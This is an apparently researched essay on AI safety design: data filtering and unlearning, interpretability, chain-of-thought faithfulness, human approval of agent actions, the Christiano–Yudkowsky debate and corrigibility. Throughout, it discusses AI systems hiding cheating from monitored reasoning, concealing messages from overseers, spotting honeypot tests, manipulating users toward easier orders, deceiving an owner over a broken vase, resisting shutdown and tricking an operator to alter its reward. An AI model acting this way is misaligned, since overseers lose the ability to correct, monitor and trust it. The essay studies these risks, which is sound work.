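If a web page about greenhouses mentions salmonella once, a document filter must either keep the mention or delete the whole page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, called removal, a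 blank marker replaced them.

They measured the result as a slowdown in learning:

slowdown = C / C₀(L)

The slowdown is the computing used to train the filtered model divided by the computing an ordinary model needs to reach the same error on medical text. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, while deleting whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30.

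Token filtering left these models scoring near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The filtering also slightly reduced their knowledge of biology, but it did not affect more distant subjects.

The filtered models could still recognise medicine as a subject. A simple classifier applied to their internal activity separated medical from non-medical words nearly as well as it did for an ordinary model, though it had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. After training to refuse medical questions, models with the medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as ordinary models did, and they didn't start refusing other questions. Rathi and Radford think the models learn to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This helps a developer who wants a model to decline such questions, but it is a drawback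 for an epistemic exclusion, because an AI that can detect a gap in its knowledge knows where to look if it wants to fill it.

### Removing knowledge after a model has learned it

Unlearning tries to erase a subject from the finished model without changing the training data. One method, RMU, trains the model so that forbidden text produces internal activity resembling a random pattern, while its response to other text stays the same. Another, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal activity on forbidden text differs from what it was before.

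Both methods can make a model look more ignorant than filtering does, but the knowledge returns faster with retraining. Rathi and Radford found that an RMU model started with much higher error on medical text than their filtered models, but the error dropped almost at once when they retrained it. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed one thirteenth as much medical text as the token-removal model to catch up with an ordinary model. RMU's disadvantage also grew with model size.

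Circuit breaking failed even without an attack. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model to its own documents. Although this text had nothing to do with biological weapons, the models with circuit breaking quickly recovered the forbidden knowledge, while the models trained on filtered data did not. Unlearning therefore seems to block access to knowledge that the model still has.

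But circuit breaking, unlike filtering, made models worse at using forbidden facts even when given a passage containing them. Combining the two methods protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. No combination withstood an attacker who retrained the model and then gave it the facts.

### Keeping a subject in a removable part

Deleting data depends on finding it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to make a network store a subject in a part that they could later remove. They divided the network's parameters θ into a small group, θ_forget, and the rest, θ_retain. Training then treated three kinds of text differently:

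1. Text that clearly concerns the unwanted subject changes only θ_forget. The training procedure computes the usual update and sets the part for θ_retain to zero.
2. Text that clearly does not concern the subject passes through the network with θ_forget switched off. The rest of the network therefore learns to work without it.
3. Text with an uncertain label changes both groups as usual.

After training, the developers set the parameters θ_forget to zero. The method's advantage is that once θ_forget has begun to specialise, unlabelled text about the subject also mostly changes θ_forget, and this reduces the effect of some labelling errors.

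The team first tested this on a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. When some of the Spanish text was unlabeled, their method removed more Spanish than filtering did, although the model's English was slightly worse. Less information leaked into the rest of the network as the team increased the model from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

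They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed biology. At any given level of general knowledge, it knew less biology than models trained on filtered data, though it took 6% more compute to reach the same level of general knowledge. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to recover the removed knowledge, compared with 13 million for RMU. However, a model trained with a strict filter that also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science took just as long to relearn biology. The method's benefit is therefore a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge, rather than more durable removal.

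| Study | Subject removed | Largest model | Resistance to retraining | Cost to other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Weapons of mass destruction | Not stated | Not tested | No significant loss |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion parameters | About 300 million tokens | None observed |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion parameters | 13 times as much text as RMU | Slight loss in biology |
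| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million parameters | 92 million tokens, against 13 million for RMU | 6% more computing |

Filtering is also used in training deployed systems. Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers filter their pretraining data in some basic way for safety. As of 2025, though, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers they cited had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result. There is therefore little public evidence of how completely filtering keeps these systems ignorant of a chosen subject. None of these methods provides the other half of an epistemic exclusion, an AI that does not want to know.

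### Do models work out the missing facts?

If the basement argument is right, a good enough learner will infer a missing fact from the traces it leaves in other facts. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) by training GPT-3.5 further on thousands of statements about the distance and direction between known cities and "City 50337", which was really Paris. No statement named Paris, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. Each distance puts the unknown city on a circle around a known one, and three circles are normally enough to fix a single point.

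After this training, the team asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the distances or letting it reason in writing. Across five hidden cities and ten training runs, it named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use the answer to respond to other questions. When asked to choose a common food of the unknown place from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct one a probability of 57%.

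The other tasks had mixed results. Models that had seen only pairs of numbers could often write the simple function that produced them, such as x + 14, but struggled with more complicated ones. When two unnamed functions produced the numbers, GPT-3.5 identified them poorly, though better than chance. From single coin flips, 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models learned enough about a coin's bias for the team to tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the team compared them.

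This is good evidence that a language model can reconstruct a fact that appears nowhere in its training text, but weaker evidence that a model would reconstruct a science filtered out of that text. The team supplied about 5,000 clues for each city and trained the model on nothing else, whereas clues in a filtered collection of web pages are scattered among unrelated text. The model also already knew Paris by name, so it only had to recognise the city from the clues. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

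Those models are now old, and the ability may have grown. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites later work in which language models could describe a behaviour that researchers had trained them to display. In Rathi and Radford's filtering experiments, filtered models still improved on medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered models, and this slowdown increased with model size. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

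Both sets of results fit Yudkowsky's caveat about partial exclusion. A wide gap in knowledge around a technical subject can last in a moderately capable model, especially if developers also delete some of the neighbouring text. The basement argument concerns a predictor far better than any of these models, and nobody has tested an exclusion on such a predictor.

### People as the excluded subject

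A behaviorist AI would need a filter that removes knowledge of people, which is much harder to isolate than knowledge of medicine. Medicine has its own journals and vocabulary, but nearly everything people write contains information about people, because the next sentence of a letter or an argument depends on what its writer believes and wants. A language model that predicts such text well has to represent some of those beliefs and desires. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in an artificial, computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Language models are trained on human text, and the behaviorist AI remains an informal proposal.

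Some researchers have proposed removing a narrower kind of knowledge about people, which is how they test and supervise AI systems. Rathi and Radford mention filtering out text about honeypots, which are tests that tempt an AI to misbehave, and about methods for monitoring its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues suggest deleting research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive people or sabotage their work. Neither team tested its suggestion.

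O'Brien and colleagues point to two earlier studies in which models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that need no precise knowledge. A filter might therefore remove the design of a particular honeypot, which is a precise fact. It probably wouldn't remove skill at persuasion, because a model can learn that from advertisements, novels and ordinary arguments. A model might also identify a situation as a possible test because it looks artificial, even if the training data contained nothing about tests.

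## Can operators see and approve what the AI is doing?

An AI can often work out a fact it lacks, so operators can't rely on its ignorance to prevent a harmful plan. They may also want to watch how it uses what it knows. In his lists, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should think in concepts its operators can understand, show them its plan before carrying it out, and leave dangerous steps to them where possible. A system can do one of these well and fail at another. A chess program can show its move and wait for permission to play it, but it may have chosen the move by searching billions of positions, too many for a person to follow.

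### Why Yudkowsky preferred legible thinking to explanations

The wiki page *Understandability principle*, last edited in March 2017, says that the better developers understand what happens inside an AI, the more likely they are to align it. The page acknowledges that such a broad principle may be little more than an "applause light", a phrase that wins approval but conveys little. Its narrower aims include "passive transparency", which presumably means that people can read the AI's internals without its help, and having the AI represent its preferences explicitly. *Effability principle* gives a reason for making preferences explicit. If designers don't write a utility function into an advanced AI, it will probably end up with something like one anyway, and they won't know where it is.

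Conceptual legibility extends this aim from the AI's preferences to the rest of its thinking. Yudkowsky asked for reasonably short descriptions in the operators' language, not the shortest possible ones, because he expected any extreme to bring other oddities. He wanted to avoid an AI that thinks in a way nobody can follow and then explains itself.

He had considered such an AI in an earlier debate. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had proposed an AGI that works like Google Maps:

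1. It turns the user's request into a utility function.
2. It predicts the outcome of each possible action.
3. It finds the action whose outcome has the highest utility.
4. It reports that action and its predicted consequences, and the user decides what to do.

Yudkowsky thought that the last step hid much of the difficulty. Suppose the AI recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. If the user asks why, the true answer may be a calculation that no person can check. The designers might then require the plan to be understandable, but they would have to define understanding in a form the AI can use. Let S(m) be the score that message m earns under their definition. The AI then sends

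m* = argmax S(m)

where argmax means "the option with the highest score". The AI is now searching through possible messages for the one that has the strongest effect on a person.

A commenter's example, which Yudkowsky adapted, shows how this can go wrong even if the AI never lies. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient commits suicide, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost. If S instead measures how good the final result is, the AI may tell the patient something false because the patient's acting on it will lead to that result. If S measures the patient's happiness, the AI has a reason to recommend drugs.

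Directly reading the AI's internal state avoids this problem as long as nothing has selected that state for its effect on the reader. Developers could accidentally lose this advantage by repeatedly retraining an AI until its thoughts looked acceptable, because this would also select for thoughts that look acceptable but aren't.

### Reading a trained network

Developers of current neural networks start far from this ideal. The page *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers its title question with "No." According to the page, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had solved the problem of opaque AI reasoning. Researchers at the leading laboratories who study the inside of AI models rejected the claim.

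One of their methods is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to translate the first network's internal state into separate concepts. The state is a list of numbers, x, and a single number usually has no clear meaning because it contributes to many concepts at once. The method works as follows:

1. Researchers run the original network on a large amount of text and record x for each word.
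2. They train the autoencoder to turn x into a much longer list of features, f, and then rebuild x from f.
3. They penalise it for using many features at once, so that only a few are active for any word.
4. They collect the passages in which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "legal language".
5. They raise or lower the feature inside the original network and check whether the output changes as the label suggests.

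In a simple version, the autoencoder minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt state, the features fᵢ are never negative, and λ sets how strongly the training favours using few of them.

Researchers can estimate how much of the network's behaviour the features capture by putting x̂ in place of x and measuring how much worse the network predicts text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its prediction error is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the rebuilt state and 7.0 with the state deleted. The features then recover

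(7.0 − 2.2) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 96%

of the performance. This sounds nearly complete, but a much smaller network might also have an error of 2.2. In that case, the features miss everything that makes the larger network better than the smaller one, which may include the abilities that worry its operators. A high percentage also doesn't show that the labels are right.

Sparse autoencoders describe a network after training. Developers could instead try to make the network easier to understand by forcing most of its connection weights to zero during training. If each unit in an ordinary network takes input from 1,000 others, a researcher tracing a unit's behaviour back two steps has to consider a million paths (1,000 × 1,000). If each unit can take input from only five others, there are 25 paths. The researcher can then remove the units that a particular task doesn't need and may be left with a circuit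 small enough to draw.

The restriction leaves a network with fewer working connections, so it can do less than an ordinary network of the same size. Developers can compensate by making it larger, but that takes more computing. KANSI also requires developers to give up performance for control, and Christiano expected people to refuse that trade.

Neither approach gives Yudkowsky what he asked for. The autoencoder has a precise objective, and researchers use it on real networks, but they label the concepts only after the network has formed them. Sparse connections make a calculation easier to trace but don't ensure that its parts match anything an operator has a word for. Conceptual legibility in his sense has still only been described in words, since the 2022 list doesn't define what counts as a short description or explain how to train an AI to think in such descriptions.

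### Reasoning written in words

Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like conceptual legibility, because the reasoning is in the operators' own language. It is also more likely to reflect the model's thinking than an explanation written afterwards. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each word it produces. When a problem needs more steps than that, the model can use the text as working memory, which operators can read.

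However, training a model to reach correct answers doesn't require the text to describe how it reached them. Researchers can test for a mismatch by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions this. They can then calculate

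faithfulness = (answers that changed and whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (answers that changed)

A model can follow a hint but give a different justification, so a harmless-looking chain of thought doesn't prove that the reasoning was harmless. Testing models with inserted hints covers only the influences researchers thought to insert, so it can't measure how often a model leaves out other considerations.

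The pressure that Yudkowsky worried about also affects written reasoning. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn to leave cheating out of its reasoning instead of learning not to cheat. Taylor and colleagues' example of secret messages in cat pictures applies here too, since text can carry information that an overseer without the key will not notice. Monitoring is therefore more informative when developers do not reward or penalise the reasoning and use it only to decide which actions to investigate.

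### Inspecting a plan before it runs

Operators may not need to understand all of an AI's reasoning if they can check the plan it produces. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* divides this problem into three parts. The AI has to identify outcomes that fulfill the task, find an acceptable way to reach one without bad side effects, and let the user verify the plan by asking further questions. An AI could do the first two and still leave its user unable to tell whether the plan is safe.

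How much the user has to check depends on how well the AI understands them. At the lowest level in Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, the AI knows nothing about human intentions beyond the task itself. If the user asks it to cure cancer, they may have to veto plans that remove the cancer and kill the patient. An AI at the next level has some background knowledge of what people care about, so it could presumably discard many of these plans itself. This conflicts with behaviorism, because an AI that knows less about people is less able to manipulate them but leaves them more plans to check.

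Follow-up questions also help only if the answers are reliable. A user who asks "Will this paint poison anyone?" learns little if the AI chooses its answer to influence the user. Checking the plan still requires some access to the AI's reasoning or an independent way to test its predictions.

In late 2024, researchers still treated verification as an open problem for systems much weaker than a task-directed AGI. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists among its open challenges how an agent should help a person verify its behaviour and how much detail it should give. The level of detail is hard to choose because a full record of an agent's work may take longer to read than the work would take to do, while a summary has to omit things, and the agent usually decides what to omit.

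### What should the AI ask?

The AI can ask questions while it works instead of presenting a finished plan. Arbital never developed this idea far. According to its summary, an advanced agent that checks things with its user will probably run into some standard problems, such as how to decide which questions matter most and how to avoid manipulating the user.

An AI that can question its user may still ask the wrong question. In an old machine learning story, researchers supposedly trained a network to find tanks hidden in a forest, but they had taken all the photographs with tanks on sunny days and all those without tanks on cloudy days. The network learned to recognise sunshine. In Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, Yudkowsky imagined that this network could ask its user for help. Because it already classifies pictures by brightness, it shows the user random patterns of medium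 brightness to find where the boundary lies. The user correctly answers "not tanks" each time, and the network learns only that a picture must be very bright to count as tanks, which makes its wrong rule more precise.

A useful question would be about a tank on a cloudy day or an empty forest on a sunny one, because "tanks" and "sunshine" give different answers. To ask it, the AI first has to notice that a second rule is plausible. Yudkowsky suggested two ways to find one:

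- The AI generates random examples of the rule it has learned and checks whether it can tell them apart from the real examples. Here, random bright pictures would look nothing like photographs of tanks, so the rule must be missing something.
- The AI blocks the rule it has learned and tries to learn another from the same data. With brightness blocked, it might discover the tanks.

He offered these only as possible approaches. One commenter thought that a moderately sophisticated AI could already predict how a person would classify the doubtful pictures, so the problem would be getting the AI to care about the answer. The reply was that an AI may also be learning from examples what a "user" is and what a user wants, in which case it can't use that knowledge to resolve an ambiguity in those same examples.

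Language-model agents have a version of this problem in ordinary use. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) points out that a model fills the gaps in a request with preferences learned from the general population, which may not suit the person asking. This could be harmful in medical diagnosis, for example. The paper recommends that the model ask clarifying questions that narrow down the possible solutions.

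A simple calculation shows what makes such a question efficient. Suppose that an order has n equally likely interpretations and that a question divides them into groups of size n₁, n₂ and so on. After the answer, the expected number left is

(n₁² + n₂² + …) / n

Suppose "paint the cars pink" has eight equally likely interpretations. A question that divides them four and four leaves four, while one that separates a single interpretation from the rest leaves (1 + 49)/8 = 6.25 on average. An AI designed to save its user's time would ask the first question. But if the single interpretation involves poisonous paint, the second is far more important. The AI has to identify which mistakes would be serious, and it can't ask about an interpretation it hasn't considered.

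### How often should people be involved?

Some steps may be too dangerous for the AI ever to take without the operators' permission, such as searches across every subject, which the minimality principle restricts. Arbital also proposes that the operators validate the results of each search before the AI continues. This second check makes sense because a search that seemed reasonable in advance can still return a dangerous idea.

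Operator-looping goes further by having people do a step themselves when they can do it fast enough. An operator might, for instance, choose between two ways of disposing of old paint, but could not work out the route of every painting robot.

In the comments on Arbital, Christiano argued that a Task AGI would need people for every medium-term or long-term decision, and that this would quickly become impractical. To make those decisions, people might need advice from other AI systems, each of which would need human decisions of its own. If every decision required advice from three systems, for five levels, the first decision would depend on 3⁵ = 243 human decisions at the bottom level alone. Christiano argued that the work could grow exponentially, which is much worse than a fixed increase of, say, 100 times.

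Christiano proposed a "pseudo-genie" that, whenever the original Task AGI would consult a person, usually predicts the person's response and acts on that. It consults the person with only a small probability. Christiano claimed that it would fail catastrophically only if a prediction was wrong or if the original AI would have failed catastrophically too. He also thought that most wrong predictions would be harmless, because even a crude model of people is enough to predict that they wouldn't issue an instruction that would foreseeably kill them.

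Yudkowsky worried that something in the AI might search for proposals that people would approve, and find an extreme one that they would approve by mistake. The AI would then correctly predict that the operator would say yes to a plan that would kill the operator. This is a strong objection to predicted approval, but it applies equally to real approval, because an operator asked in person would make the same mistake. Predicted approval, which Christiano proposed, at least takes less of the operator's time.

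They also disagreed about what people would contribute. Christiano reasoned that an AI better than people at everything, including predicting people, would have no need to involve them. Yudkowsky agreed that early Task AGIs would need people for abilities they lacked, but gave another reason why later ones would need them. Some questions, such as what to value or how to respond to blackmail, may have several answers that an intelligent agent could hold consistently. On such questions, more intelligence would not lead the AI to the human answer, so people would still have to supply it.

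### How questions can become a means of manipulation

An AI that depends on people's answers has a reason to influence those answers. Yudkowsky, in *User manipulation*, noted that a Task AGI trained to follow instructions will, by default, expect more success if it receives easier ones. It could encourage easier instructions without lying, by asking whether the user really wants *every* car painted, describing the difficult option at length, or raising the matter when the user is in a hurry. Each question might look considerate on its own.

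The problem can begin while the AI is still learning the task. In an example on Arbital, one person holds strawberries and other objects in front of a camera, and a second person presses a button for each strawberry. "Strawberries" and "things that make this person press the button" fit the training examples equally well. An AI that learned the latter might study the person and look for other ways to get the button pressed.

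Yudkowsky suggested using the causes of the data to separate the two goals. The object affects the person, who affects the button:

object → person → button

Designers would require the learned goal to be a simple property of the object that relates to the button presses, and forbid any goal that refers to the person pressing the button. To enforce this, they need to know which parts of the AI's world model represent the object and the person. Conceptual legibility would provide that knowledge, so protecting the approval process from manipulation depends partly on being able to read the AI's internals.

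### Approval requests in working systems

Approval has come closer to practical use than legible thinking has, because coding agents already stop to ask a person for permission. But the person may approve these requests without exercising any judgement.

In Shi and colleagues' experiments with Progent, careful review reduced the share of successful attacks from 1.0% to zero. But the reviewer presumably knew that the experiment was about attacks and had no other work to finish. The experiments used automatic approval to simulate a careless user, so they don't measure how often ordinary users are careless.

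Approval rates are also hard to interpret by themselves. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, two of which are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them, and someone who approves everything without reading would approve 100%. The rates are almost identical, although only the perfect reviewer stops the harmful actions. To tell such reviewers apart, a company could insert requests it knows are bad and count how many each reviewer rejects, much as airports test screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans.

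Users might stop reading approval requests after checking hundreds and finding nothing wrong, especially since each pause delays the work the agent was supposed to speed up. Sending fewer, better-chosen requests should help, but someone or something has to decide which actions need approval. If the agent decides, a harmful agent can leave out the request that matters. A fixed permission rule avoids this but can't recognise when ordinary actions are dangerous in combination.

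A system that works much faster than its operators makes careful review harder still. Suppose that an AI takes ten significant steps per second and that an operator needs 30 seconds to judge one. In an eight-hour shift, the AI takes 288,000 steps and the operator can review 960, or one in 300. If a harmful plan contains ten steps that would reveal it, and the operator picks steps at random, the chance of seeing at least one of them is

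1 − (1 − 1/300)¹⁰ ≈ 3%

The AI could group its steps so that the operator reviews everything, but each decision would then cover 300 steps in the same 30 seconds. It could wait for the operator to answer properly, but it would give up most of its speed. Or the operators could use another AI to choose what they see. Their safety would then depend on whether that AI notices the right steps and reports them honestly.

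Current coding agents usually ask about things a competent user could judge, such as whether to run a command or change a file. Good results with these agents would show that people can supervise work they understand at a pace they can follow, but not that an operator could recognise a flaw in a plan that took the AI the equivalent of years of human thought, even if the AI waited as long as needed for an answer.

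## Do the properties add up to a safe and useful system?

Yudkowsky treated most of the limits he proposed as separate problems for researchers to solve. Christiano thought an AI could learn most of them from its operators, and that a system would be at a serious disadvantage if it kept needing human instructions. Later writers disagreed about whether a list of limits is a sensible way to design a safe AI, and a few proposed complete designs that combine several limits.

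### Learning the limits instead of specifying them

In Christiano's approach, the AI treats the order "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. That approval would depend partly on whether a step helps get the cars painted, and also on most of Yudkowsky's other requirements. For example, people would reject plans with huge side effects, so the AI would learn to avoid such effects without anyone having to define an impact measure.

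In the comments on Arbital, Christiano gave several reasons to start by posing everything as a learning problem. Doing so makes a vague philosophical question precise, because solving it then means something like earning more reward in a particular training environment. Future researchers will also have better learning systems, so today's researchers should look for problems that learning can't solve and postpone the rest. Hand-coded methods also have a poor record against learned ones. Christiano would work on a single limit, such as low impact, only after posing everything as a learning problem and finding that the limit was both hard and important.

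Yudkowsky worried mainly about timing. If a simple learning system showed a fault, Christiano might expect greater predictive power to fix it, but Yudkowsky was not sure the world would last that long. He also suspected they disagreed about how dangerous it is to rely on a system that nobody understands even in the abstract. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

Later experiments give some support to each side. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a list of permitted actions written by the language model itself stopped most attacks, although nobody had specified by hand what each task required. But the simulated teacher that learned to say nothing shows that a trained system can satisfy a limit in a way its designers did not want.

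### The pseudo-genie

Christiano compared a Task AGI, or genie, with what he called an act-based agent. A genie gets its short-term goals by asking people, while an act-based agent predicts what they would say if asked. He thought the only advantage of asking was that it avoids prediction errors. In the comments on Arbital, he made the comparison exact by describing a pseudo-genie, an ordinary genie altered to predict most of the answers it would otherwise ask people for.

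This would stop the exponential growth in human decisions that he expected from a genie. If each decision requires advice from three AI systems, but these consult a person only 1% of the time and otherwise rely on predictions that need no further advice, each human decision leads to an average of 0.03 more instead of three.

Christiano's weak claim about safety is that any new catastrophe requires an inaccurate prediction. This is nearly true by construction, but no predictor is always accurate. His strong claim is that, if the person behaves sensibly, only predictions that seem "obviously and badly wrong" can cause a new catastrophe.

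Christiano based the strong claim on his view that most of an AI's errors about people are harmless, since they do not make it pursue an alien goal. The AI could also reject any instruction with even a 1% chance of provoking a vigorous objection. He said this check should work on predicted human instructions, but might fail on plans optimised to pass it.

He set aside one exception, which was that the AI might believe it was in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence was about to replace the user, and so make absurd predictions about what the user would say.

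### Rare mistakes that add up

Yudkowsky accepted the weak claim "so long as nothing goes wrong". The person could lose track of the work, for example. Someone whom the pseudo-genie consults only once in 100 times has not seen the other 99 questions, and may answer differently from someone who answered them all and remembers them.

He also questioned what "obviously wrong" means. In one example, a person can look into ten barrels and the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The prediction is reasonable given the evidence, but obviously wrong to anyone who can see the balls. The barrels stand for questions of value that earlier answers don't settle, and Yudkowsky thought the possibility of such cases was the reason to keep people involved.

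A series of reasonable predictions can also be catastrophic as a whole. Suppose that a genie gives its operator ten chances to notice a flaw, and that the operator has a 60% chance of missing it each time. If the misses are independent, the operator misses the flaw all ten times with probability

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

A pseudo-genie that always predicts the most likely response predicts a miss all ten times, so the flaw always gets through. Yudkowsky thought this exact case was unlikely, because a person who misses a flaw once will probably miss it again.

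He was more worried about an important remark that a person would make at least once in every 100 rounds of instructions. In any single round, the best prediction is that the person won't make it. If the pseudo-genie predicts this every time, the remark never comes, with catastrophic results. Choosing responses at random according to their probability helps, but not enough. With an independent 1% chance in each round, the remark is still missing from all 100 rounds with probability

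0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The pseudo-genie would have to recognise that someone who has stayed silent for 99 rounds is almost certain to speak in the next. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that leaving out the remark in round 100 would then be a large, obvious error. Yudkowsky replied that a system with only a partial understanding of people might well make this error. He added that there may be no final round, only a gradual decline over a million simulated ones.

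By the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano mostly agreed about the logic. Yudkowsky thought that a genie would be fairly easy to convert if it could reliably predict its orders and people knew it was reliable. But he expected most genies worth building to lack this ability at the most critical moments. A behaviorist genie would lack it by design, because it isn't allowed to model its operators well enough. Christiano's argument therefore shows that much of the burden of consulting people comes from the AI's inability to predict them, which is deliberate in a behaviorist design. It doesn't show that people are unnecessary in the limited systems Yudkowsky had in mind.

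Yudkowsky suggested that the dispute reflected a broader difference about risk. He compared building a superhuman AI to building a space shuttle, which one O-ring at the wrong temperature can destroy, and thought that enough structural problems that seem minor would add up to certain death. Christiano agreed that they differed about the risk, but attributed this to different views on how competent humanity is and how fast AI will develop. He thought their practical disagreements came more from different approaches to research.

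### Does a safe AI need a list?

In June 2022, before publishing his fictional list, Yudkowsky challenged readers of LessWrong to write their own principles for a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction. Christiano's reply was that a list was the wrong level of abstraction for building such a system or thinking about it. He thought corrigibility might be a "crisp" property, meaning that a clear gap separates it from its opposite, and illustrated this with an AI that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning a house. Suppose that the owner rates its behaviour out of ten, with these invented scores:

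| What the AI does | Owner's rating |
|---|---|
| Tells the owner about the vase | 9 |
| Clears up the pieces and says nothing | 6 |
| Makes a weak attempt to hide the evidence | 2 |
| Buys an identical vase and lies so well that the owner never finds out | 10 |

The owner would like the last behaviour least if they understood it, but it gets the highest score because they don't notice anything wrong. The highly rated behaviours therefore form two separate groups, one where the owner is informed and one where the AI has deceived the owner completely. Small deceptions fall between these groups and score badly because the owner discovers them. Christiano found the same pattern in an AI that resists shutdown and in one that hides its thoughts from the people inspecting it.

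If the gap is real, designers don't need to draw the boundary exactly, because many slightly different definitions would separate the two groups. But Christiano had no formal description of the space in which the groups are separate, and did not expect ordinary training to stay reliably on the right side of the gap. Commenters asked whether the groups would remain separate among the far more varied plans available in the real world. A system that searches widely might find a series of small, acceptable-looking steps from one group to the other.

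One reply suggested that lists could still be useful if their principles made the corrigible group harder to leave, made the deceptive group harder to reach or less deadly, or closed off easy routes between the two. Low impact might help with the second, since an elaborate deception often requires complicated changes to the world, but the reply did not claim that it would do so reliably.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, answered the challenge with a list that he wrote in about 40 minutes. It overlaps with Yudkowsky's but relies more on outside checks and models of people. He suggested giving the AI a small cost for every operation it performs, hiding tripwires in its surroundings and having fast external programs watch for unusual behaviour. One of his proposals for preventing the AI from gathering resources was to penalise the mutual information between the AI, A, and some distant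 part of the world, E:

I(A; E) = Σ p(a, e) log₂( p(a, e) / (p(a) p(e)) )

The mutual information between the AI's state and E is zero if the state reveals nothing about E. If the AI is equally likely to mine a certain asteroid or leave it alone, and its state reveals which, the mutual information is one bit. Kulveit also wanted models that predict human approval and ethical judgements, which a behaviorist AI could not contain. Two people working from the same request produced lists with incompatible entries, so a designer can't make a system safer just by combining every suggestion.

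The last principle on Yudkowsky's list is that the AI should be able to invent missing safeguards for itself, which might make the other principles unnecessary. He advised teams in a hurry not to rely on it because it is much harder to specify than the rest. He thought a team that could build such an AI and trust it should instead build something closer to human values.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

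Max Harms, an alignment researcher, later drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that developers should train an AI to have corrigibility as its *only* goal, and that trying to assemble it from separate parts would fail. He expected the general idea of corrigibility to be simple enough for ordinary people to learn, and far simpler than human values.

Harms disagreed with Christiano's view that an AI which serves people's short-term preferences will be corrigible because people prefer it to be. Most short-term preferences concern other things. If someone asks a robot for coffee, the robot might cure cancer instead, since the person would presumably like that more. The robot would satisfy the person's preferences without being under their control. Similarly, an AI that values obedience as one good among many could refuse to shut down if it expected the other benefits to outweigh the disobedience.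 If corrigibility were its only goal, it would have no other benefits to weigh against it.

He also objected to Christiano's vase example because some owners would rather have the vase replaced and hear nothing about it. For them, good service and complete deception can look almost the same, so there may be no gap between the two groups of behaviours. Christiano had acknowledged that a good AI might not mention the vase, to save the owner's attention, but thought this would not change which behaviours belong together.

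Harms's proposal rejects behaviorism, because his AI would spend much of its time thinking about the person it serves. It also needs the first version to be corrigible enough to help its makers correct its remaining flaws. Yudkowsky expected training to leave strange exceptions that appear only in unfamiliar situations, much as small changes to an image can fool a classifier. Harms agreed that the first version would probably be only partly corrigible, but he expected that developers could fairly easily train it to raise an alarm and stop when it noticed a seriously unfamiliar situation. The experiments on unfamiliar images are evidence against this, since a detector that recognised one kind almost perfectly could do worse than guessing on another.

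### An AI in a sealed room

Yudkowsky told Christiano that a fully specified program that did something pivotal, and never killed anyone except through a factual error, would solve the alignment problem in principle. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes the design that comes closest to meeting this standard, Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), which combines a bounded goal, a narrow set of actions and physical confinement.

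The AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It can only print text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Work is divided into episodes, and the AI tries to maximise its reward for the current episode alone. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the AI receives zero for any remaining steps. It can therefore affect the outside world only through the operator, and only after the episode has ended, so taking over the world would not increase the reward it is trying to maximise.

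This removes the usual reason to seek power, but only if the AI understands its situation correctly. It might instead believe that its reward is whatever number is in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the AI's experience as well as the true one. The AI could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later change the number.

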